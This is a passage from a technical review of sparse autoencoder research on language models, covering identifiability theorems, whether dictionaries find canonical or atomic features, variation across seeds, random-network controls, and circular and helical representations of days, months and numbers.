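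One of their examples uses the triangle, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Even with the true feature directions as its weights, the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, losing two of the features. No other decoder could reliably recover the original strengths either, because the compression maps strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 to the same activation vector. An autoencoder can therefore return the wrong strengths even if it has identified every direction correctly.

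The limit is demanding. With 200 independent features, each present on only 1% of inputs, about 60% of inputs contain two or more. To bring that share below 1%, each feature would have to be present on fewer than about 0.07% of inputs. Cui and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity with 200 features in 20 dimensions and found that each latent responded to fewer features as S rose. For Pythia-160M, a real language model, they allowed 32 active latents at a time. This is far more than one, though they chose the number and it doesn't measure how many features were present.

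### A guarantee and its conditions

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* contains a more encouraging theorem. It proves that the data fix the feature directions if four conditions hold:

1. No input contains more than a small, fixed number of features.
2. When a feature is present, its average strength is not too small.
3. Among the inputs with any given feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is much smaller than 1/√n.
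4. The feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

The theorem allows more features than dimensions and doesn't require feature strengths to follow a particular probability distribution. It also doesn't require the number of features to be known in advance, whereas the earlier theorems that the paper discusses take this number as given. The theorem identifies the features up to reordering, rescaling and splitting, where another dictionary breaks one feature into several directions that add up to it. The true set is then the smallest one, though the theorem compares it only with other sets that meet the same conditions.

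The limit on co-occurrence is strict. With 10,000 features, 1/√n is 1%, so any two features would have to occur together on much less than 1% of the inputs that contain either of them. "Animal" and "dog" fail this condition for any n, because all inputs with "dog" also contain "animal". The alternative account, with "dog" and "animal other than a dog" as the features, meets the condition because the two never occur together. But their directions, a + d and a, are only 45° apart, which is too close to meet the condition on directions. The theorem therefore applies to neither account and can't be used to choose between them.

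The paper also proves that a particular training method finds all the features under further assumptions, including that the directions are random, all features occur about equally often, and there are enough latents. Simulations suggest that the limit on co-occurrence matters in practice too. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features the method recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or 6.25%. The paper notes that the theorem gives sufficient conditions, and in some simulations the method also worked outside the range the theorem covers.

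### From the theorems to a language model

To conclude that an autoencoder has found *the* features of a language model, one needs four premises:

1. Existence: some set of features generates the model's activations, which are sums of the features' directions.
2. Conditions: these features meet the requirements of a theorem, such as sparsity and low co-occurrence.
3. Uniqueness: no other set that meets the requirements gives the same activations.
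4. Training: the autoencoder has found this set.

The theorems assume that true features exist and prove that, under certain conditions, they are unique. Tang and colleagues assume a function that assigns true feature strengths to every input, and *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* starts with a list of concepts and the probabilities of their combinations. But people don't write sentences by drawing "animal" and "dog" from a list, and a language model computes its activations from the text and its weights.

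One can always write activations as h = Wf, for instance by treating each neuron as a feature. The existence premise is therefore trivial unless it also requires f to be sparse or simple in some specified way. A dictionary that reconstructs a model's activations well with few active latents shows that a sparse description exists, but not that the features in it generated the activations, as the two accounts of the dog inputs illustrate.

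The conditions are hard to check, because a direct check requires knowing the features. Measuring how often an autoencoder's latents are active together can give the wrong answer. In the dictionary with a and a + d, the latents are never active together, although "animal" is present every time "dog" is. Concepts in language also form hierarchies, such as poodle, dog and animal. If all three are features, poodle and dog exceed the limit on co-occurrence, and so do dog and animal. Recovery is not impossible above the limit, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Shi and colleagues point out that a positive theorem applies to real activations only if its assumptions hold or a further result covers their violation. They add that the negative theorems also concern specified models and don't prove that every trained dictionary has these faults.

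Researchers could get around some of these limits by choosing the inputs, which provides information that a fixed sample of activations may lack. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Liu (2026) about functions that are sums of terms, each of which depends on the input along one direction. Someone who can choose the inputs and observe noisy outputs can identify the directions, even if there are more directions than dimensions. This theorem too assumes that the function has the required form.

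Another option is to drop the premise that true features exist. Costa and Tolooshams cite Dorrell (2026), which does this by explaining absorption and splitting from the conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy. This approach can explain why a training objective favours a dictionary of a and a + d over one of a and d, but it gives no reason to call either dictionary wrong.

If all four premises held in every training run, autoencoders trained separately on the same activations would find the same directions, apart from differences in order, scale and splitting. Researchers can test this, and the directions often differ in other ways. At least one premise must fail in those cases, but the differences alone don't show which.

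## Canonical units and what sparse autoencoders find

Many researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a language model's own features, and not just a useful description of its activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) makes this hope precise by defining a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set has no equally good alternative, a complete set includes every feature needed to explain the network, and an atomic set contains only units that can't be divided into smaller ones. A set can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if a network represented only colours and shapes, a set of single colours could be atomic but incomplete, because it leaves out shapes, and a set of coloured shapes could be complete but not atomic, because each unit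 combines a colour with a shape.

### Feature splitting

An early reason for doubt was feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues saw in 2023 when they compared dictionaries of different sizes. In a smaller dictionary, one latent responded to base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text.

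Splitting would be harmless if it eventually stopped, because one could enlarge the dictionary until it did and treat the resulting latents as the model's features. Bricken and colleagues chose to study a one-layer model partly because they thought it would have fewer "true features" than a larger one, so that even a small dictionary might cover them all.

But the training objective also favours latents for combinations of features, because it rewards sparsity. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active. Extra latents can therefore lower the loss even after every feature has its own, and we can't tell from the loss when this begins.

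Reconstruction error doesn't reveal a natural dictionary size either. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary each time from 768 latents to 98,304. The error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. The first doubling reduced the error by 18%, and the last still reduced it by 6%.

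### Sorting the latents of a larger dictionary

A larger dictionary can improve on a smaller one by describing the same information more finely or by adding information that the smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to distinguish these cases. An autoencoder's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so one can add a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one's sum and measure how the error changes. If the error falls, the latent has supplied missing information, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had this information and the sum now counts it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

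Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so they instead counted a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. In GPT-2, adding latents below this cut-off tended to reduce the error. They linked reconstruction latents to similar latents in the smaller dictionary and swapped each linked group as a whole to avoid the double counting.

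Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, error was higher than on other inputs by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Repeatedly adding novel latents and then swapping the rest took the dictionary in steps from 768 latents to 12,288, and each step included novel latents.

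This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary in each pair was incomplete. It can't show that every dictionary is incomplete, because a complete one might exist at a size nobody has tried.

The line between novel and reconstruction latents is also somewhat arbitrary. Leask and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.4 for two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B after looking at the data. Even 0.7 is a loose cut-off. It allows an angle of about 45°, so the mixed direction a + d from the example of animals and dogs would count as a match for "animal".

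### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary at once. Splitting can't explain this, but we would expect it if a larger dictionary combined features, as in the blue square example. Leask and colleagues therefore tried to decompose the latents of a large dictionary with a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE.

A meta-SAE is trained to reconstruct the decoder directions of another autoencoder instead of activation vectors, so each latent of the original dictionary becomes one training example. In this experiment, the original dictionary had 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each original latent. The direction of a latent that responds to Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity,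 and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that start with R.

To test whether such decompositions were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with its closest counterpart in that dictionary made the meta-SAE only slightly worse.

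Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often not atomic. There is strong evidence that many directions share interpretable parts, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the unexplained variance could be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous scientists. A direction that has parts can also still work as a unit if later layers respond only to the whole, and decomposing the direction alone can't show whether they do.

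Completeness and atomicity also conflict. Adding latents makes a dictionary more complete, but it also gives the autoencoder more room to learn combinations, which are not atomic. Leask and colleagues found no size that satisfied both requirements and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. When they used single latents to predict labels such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied by dataset. A dictionary can therefore be useful for a particular task without being canonical.

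### Same data, different seeds

If an autoencoder finds a unique set of features, training it again from different random weights should give the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

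The order of the latents is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that matches the latents of the two dictionaries one to one and maximizes their average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For two dictionaries with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

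The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more seeds were added. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The latent it was paired with in a second dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second dictionary might never have found the Supreme Court latent.

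The results also depend on how the autoencoder is trained. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement after longer training and less in larger dictionaries. Autoencoders that use a ReLU and a penalty on total activation agreed more than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Earlier studies had found that small ReLU dictionaries trained on GPT-2 from different seeds shared over 90% of their latents, and Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. Better training methods might therefore make larger dictionaries more consistent too.

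That would remove an objection to canonical features without showing that the features are right. A perfect training method would learn the mixed dictionary for animals and dogs from every seed, but its "animal" latent would still fail to activate on dogs.

Dictionaries could disagree even if there are canonical units to find. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a loss function with many local optima, where training can get stuck, but such a function may still have a single best solution. Features that lie along curves could also contribute, if each dictionary divides the same curve into latents at different points.

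Sparse autoencoders can miss most features even when the data is built from a known set of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activation vectors from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%. All four found mainly the most common features but still explained about 71% of the variance.

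If autoencoders trained on language models also recover mainly common features, many of their remaining latents could depend on the seed even though the model has a definite set of features.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, go further and argue that we should expect dictionaries to vary if atomic features exist. They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most K directions from a list of M, and the weights can be recovered from the vector. They prove that no other dictionary is efficient. No dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K active directions at a time, and one with fewer than M directions in total must sometimes use at least 2K. The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries that use K or more directions at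 a time, but these aren't efficient in the paper's sense.

The theorem also assumes that every combination of K features occurs, at strengths that vary freely. This assumption excludes the dictionary of coloured shapes. A single "blue square" direction can replace "blue" and "square" if the two always occur together in the same proportion, because all blue squares then lie on one line. If the proportion varies, blue squares fill part of a plane, and describing them exactly takes two directions. Real autoencoders only approximate their inputs, so they may use a combined latent even when the proportion varies a little.

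Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle" for dictionaries that are too small to contain every atom. Given suitable data and the right sparsity, such a dictionary contains approximate versions of the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. They extend the principle, with an adjustment, to hierarchies of parent and child features, such as "animal" and "dog". Splitting would then be temporary, because a parent that disappears when it splits should come back in a larger dictionary.

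They tested these predictions on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every one of five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. With principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%. In hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, one of the two largest dictionaries recovered each level best, and some parents disappeared as dictionaries grew, then returned at larger sizes.

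The returning parents are the most interesting result, because the usual view of splitting gives no reason to expect them. They also make it harder to argue from splitting alone that atomic features don't exist. But the results don't show that the embeddings consist of atoms. Common patterns in the text might also produce persistent latents, and a comparison with principal components doesn't rule this out. The prediction also depends on choosing the right sparsity, and nobody knows the true K for a real model, though simulations by Peng and colleagues suggest some flexibility in this choice.

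Their results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. The Llama dictionaries share 30% of their latents, or about 39,000, and the Pythia dictionaries share 42%, or about 14,000. The models are different, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of dictionary size, but it shows that the number of stable latents can be larger even when the percentage is smaller.

### Latents from random networks

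Even a stable set of latents might reflect the text rather than what the network has learned from it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on Pythia models with randomised weights. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Some versions kept the trained word embeddings, while others randomised these too.

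They then calculated automated interpretability scores by having a judge use each latent's description to decide whether the tokens marked in a passage activated it. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest models, the trained networks scored noticeably higher. When the researchers gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance.

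This last result suggests why random networks can have interpretable latents. A random network still treats the same token in a consistent way, so its activations carry information about the text. Suppose that the input vectors follow the additive model Wf, with sparse strengths f. Multiplying by a random matrix R gives

R(Wf) = (RW)f

The directions change, but the strengths and their sparsity stay the same. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that random networks can preserve such structure and may make it sparser, but they do not determine which effect explains their results for transformers.

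Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks that the scores didn't reflect. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which fits the idea that these layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't show that a latent reflects learned computation, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

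This affects how much weight to give similarities between models. Bricken and colleagues found that their latent for Arabic script had a close counterpart in a second model trained from a different seed, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two latents' activations. Both models processed text from the same dataset, so the text could explain part of the match. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, which is stronger evidence. The autoencoder was trained only on activations from the middle of the model, not on their effects on its predictions, so its training did not guarantee this result.

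### Nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues used a different control, in which they kept the trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder directions at random values, so training could change only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

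The table gives results for one type of autoencoder with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately the best single latent predicts a label, where guessing scores 0.50. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about, say, a city without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
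| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also came close to the fully trained one on automated interpretability, with an average score of 0.88 compared with 0.90. But when Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests across models, layers and designs, full training was reliably better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in about two thirds of those for probing and editing. Their claim that the restricted versions match fully trained autoencoders is therefore too strong in general.

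The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 would reflect a lot of learning. It would also count as a match under the 0.4 cut-off that Leask and colleagues used for the same model.

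The fixed decoder is a stricter control, and its results are more mixed. Probing accuracy hardly fell, which suggests that probing is a poor test of whether the directions are right, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any label. Editing scores fell from 0.72 to 0.55, so learned directions seem to matter for editing, although the difference was only about 0.02 at a later layer of the same model. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

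### What fixes the atoms

Evaluations are hard to interpret partly because researchers haven't agreed on what a good dictionary should achieve. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes a goal called an atomic interpretable unit basis, in which latents match one-to-one with a given set of concepts that an explanation should use. The paper derives five requirements from this goal: latents should not duplicate one another, represent several concepts or go unused, and together they should cover every concept while only a few are active on each input.

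The atoms in this proposal depend on the chosen concepts, which the paper says must be fixed "at a stated explanatory granularity". A latent for dogs is an atom if the concepts are animal species, but it is too broad if they are breeds. Splitting should stop when the number of latents equals the number of concepts, but the person who wants the explanation chooses those concepts. Peng and colleagues instead take the atoms to be those of the most efficient exact description of the activations, regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

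The proposal makes the question of atomicity precise without requiring canonical units, but it is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can list all the concepts or check which latents stand for them. The paper measures completeness by reconstruction error. This is a doubtful substitute because reconstruction error is calculated without reference to the concepts, and autoencoders in the experiment with 3,200 known features explained most of the variance while missing most of the features.

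The paper also reports tests of more than 600 autoencoders. It ranks latents by dominance, the average share of an input's total activation that a latent contributes. A language model used each latent's description to rank three passages by how strongly they activated it, which guessing would get right 17% of the time. Average accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it is unwelcome because dominant latents make up more of any explanation. Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, meaning latents with similar decoder directions.

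Some of these near-duplicates are hard to count. In a dictionary for Pythia 160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven tokens in common, yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the logit of the same next token, "aim", by a similar amount. The latents are two units if we count by what activates them, but close to one if we count by what they add to the activations.

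## Circular and multidimensional features

Latents with similar directions may be duplicates, or they may each cover part of one multidimensional feature. The simple form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each feature has one direction, excludes such features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) argues that some language model features need at least two dimensions. Its main examples are the days of the week and the months of the year, which several models arrange in circles.

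### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. If the days are numbered from Monday (0) to Sunday (6), day k is at the angle 2πk/7, and neighboring days are about 51.4° apart. The coordinates of day k are x = cos(2πk/7) and y = sin(2πk/7).

| Day | Angle | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
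| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Adding days then amounts to a rotation. "Monday plus three days" turns the point (1, 0) by 3 × 51.4°, or 154.3°, which takes it to (−0.90, 0.43), the point for Thursday. The end of the week needs no special treatment. Friday plus three days is 205.7° + 154.3° = 360°, which is Monday again. In general, a rotation by an angle β gives

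new x = x cos β − y sin β

new y = x sin β + y cos β

Each new coordinate depends on both old ones. With only x = −0.90, a network could not distinguish Thursday from Friday, so it could not compute the day three days later.

The two coordinates are also statistically dependent. If all days are equally common, x and y are uncorrelated, but x² + y² is always 1, so each limits the values the other can take. Monday is the only day with an x of 1 and the only day with a y of 0, so these values occur together 1/7 of the time. If the coordinates were independent, they would occur together 1/49 of the time. Rotating the axes doesn't remove the dependence, because the points still lie on a circle.

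It isn't obvious whether this network has one feature, two or seven. One could count x and y as two features, but any rotated pair of axes would describe the days equally well. One could also count seven, one direction for each day. This is the sparsest description, because only one of the seven is active at a time, and a sparse autoencoder could learn it. Monday's direction has a dot product of 1 with Monday's point and at most 0.62 with any other, so a latent with a threshold between these values would be active only on Mondays. But seven separate latents leave out the order of the days, which makes addition by rotation possible. Engels and colleagues prefer to count one two-dimensional feature, the day of the week.

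### Features that cannot be split

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of d numbers to each input in some subset of all inputs. The feature is active on that subset. To exclude lists that merely combine several smaller features, they call a feature f reducible if one can rotate and shift it, as Rf + c, so that its coordinates fall into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

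- Separable: a and b are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- Mixture: the distribution is a sum of two that do not overlap, and in one of them b is always zero, so that part needs fewer dimensions.

Latitude and longitude are a possible example of a separable feature. Dog breeds would form a mixture if each breed had its own axis and every dog had only one breed. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

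Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting them. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one variable gives about another, and it is zero when they are independent. A high index therefore means, confusingly, that the feature is hard to separate. For the seven ideal points above, the index is about 1.95 bits.

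The ε-mixture index measures how much of the feature lies close to a space with fewer dimensions:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

Here the maximum is over all directions v and shifts c. In two dimensions, v and c define a straight band across the plane, and the mixture index is the largest share of points such a band can contain. The parameter ε, which Engels and colleagues set to 0.1, controls the band's width relative to the points' typical distance from its centre line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

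### Clusters of latents

These definitions lead to a multidimensional version of the superposition hypothesis, in which the activation vector is

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is an irreducible feature with one or a few dimensions, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span the subspace in which the network represents it. Any two of these subspaces must be nearly perpendicular. Engels and colleagues prove that a layer still has room for exponentially many features, although the number they can guarantee falls quickly as the features gain dimensions.

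The hypothesis also suggests that one can find such features by looking for clusters of latents in a sparse autoencoder. Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active on most inputs. The sparsity penalty instead favours many latents spread around the circle, with only a few active at a time, and neighbouring latents have similar directions. When Engels and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten latents on points from a circle, the latents' directions spread out in this way, and they note that no choice of directions was canonical.

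Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. For each cluster, they reconstructed the activations using only that cluster's latents and ignored inputs on which none of those latents was active. They then examined pairs of principal components of these reconstructions, both by eye and with the two indices.

In GPT-2 Small, they divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters. Three contained circles in calendar order: one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters and found circles for days and months, but no other clearly irreducible features. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the method misses them.

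In a ranking of all the GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two indices, the days of the week came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The indices are thus a useful filter, but the eight clusters that ranked above the days of the week lacked an equally clear interpretation.

A circle can also appear without any learning. In *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) averaged the activations of speech models over many words and found that the average follows a rough circle from the start of a word to its end. The circle appeared in all ten trained models and, less cleanly, in one untrained model. Only a trained version of that model had a circle consistent enough to locate individual word boundaries well.

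### Changing the day inside the model

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months, such as "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, close to the 7 and 12 expected from guessing. A circle in the activations therefore doesn't show that the model can do arithmetic with it.

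For Mistral and Llama, the researchers trained a linear probe that maps the first five principal components of the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They then moved this point to the position of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change to match the new day.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing only the first five principal components, but that comparison is a little unfair. The baseline left the rest of the activation unchanged, where information about the original day could counteract the replacement. The comparison with the entire activation is more informative, and it shows that two coordinates contain nearly all the information about the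 day that the model needs for this task.

Intervening on the plane from the autoencoder cluster also worked. Engels and colleagues measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a successful intervention makes the difference negative. At layer 8 of Mistral, the difference was −2.01 with the cluster's plane and −2.58 with the plane from a probe trained directly on the task. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, it was −2.32 with the cluster's plane and 0.03 with the probe's. The cluster's plane was therefore useful beyond the layer where they found it.

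They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, where it would not normally fall. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. This fits either a model that rotates the point or one that first assigns the point to one of seven regions and then handles each day separately.

### Numbers as helices

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related structure for numbers. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. The researchers approximated the activation for a number a with a linear combination of nine functions: a itself, and

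cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period T, this describes a helix, which moves forward along a line while going around a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four periods a generalized helix. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, so 3, 13 and 23 fall at the same point on it. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

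They tested the helix by running a model on a problem with the wrong number and replacing the activation at that number with the helix approximation for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the right answer at the most effective layer, compared with using the real activation for the right number or only its first nine principal components.

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine components |
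|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |

The helix does well on addition and subtraction but seems to miss something the model uses for the last three tasks. Its success on addition is not just due to fitting a flexible curve, because a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

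Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add with a "Clock" algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer. Combining two helices would require the same products of sines and cosines as rotating a weekday. The researchers could not isolate this step in the model, so they have good evidence for its inputs and outputs but not for the computation between them.

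### Where the addition happens

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. If models add numbers on circles, one might have expected it to add months by rotating around the circle of months instead.

The circle of months is present at the word "August" throughout the network. The model combines "six" and "August" at the last token, around layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token before layers 22 to 25.

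Their best evidence comes from copying activations between problems. They trained a method to find the low-dimensional subspace that carries the answer in each task. When they copied its contents from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from the question about August into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the questions about months, such copies produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but copying them led to different numbers, which would not have happened if the model had computed the answer by rotating around a twelve-month circle.

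The sums lie on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Removing 28 neurons, or 0.2% of those in layer 18, lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas removing all the other neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86%.

One of the 28 neurons responds in the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". In each case the model has to add a number ending in 7 to a number ending in 6, so the neuron has one simple arithmetic meaning, although someone who sorted its inputs by topic might call it polysemantic.

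These findings are compatible with the experiments on Llama 3 8B by Engels and colleagues. The calendar circle could store the starting day or month while the model does the addition elsewhere, in which case changing the position on the circle would change which number goes into the sum. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward, so Mistral may work differently.

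### A ring or seven points

The models' activations for the days of the week cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with little in between. Engels and colleagues looked for signs that the points between the days on the circle also have a meaning. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time.

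Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, saw similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt this explanation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

They then had the model predict the hour that follows prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a direction that distinguishes late from early, outside the plane of the ring, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model thus represents the time of day mostly outside that plane.

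When a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations still stayed close to the angle of one of the two days rather than falling between them. They moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentence became less certain.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring at constant speed in an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day's position on the ring and quickly between days. The change was smoother when they did this in a layer near the output, which may explain why Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes there.

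This is good evidence that Llama treats the days more like seven separate states than like positions on a continuous ring. But weekdays have only seven values, so other circles and curves may not be discrete. Mistral places "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. These words might be additional separate points, but they show that meaningful inputs can fall between the usual ones.

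### Linear but not one-dimensional

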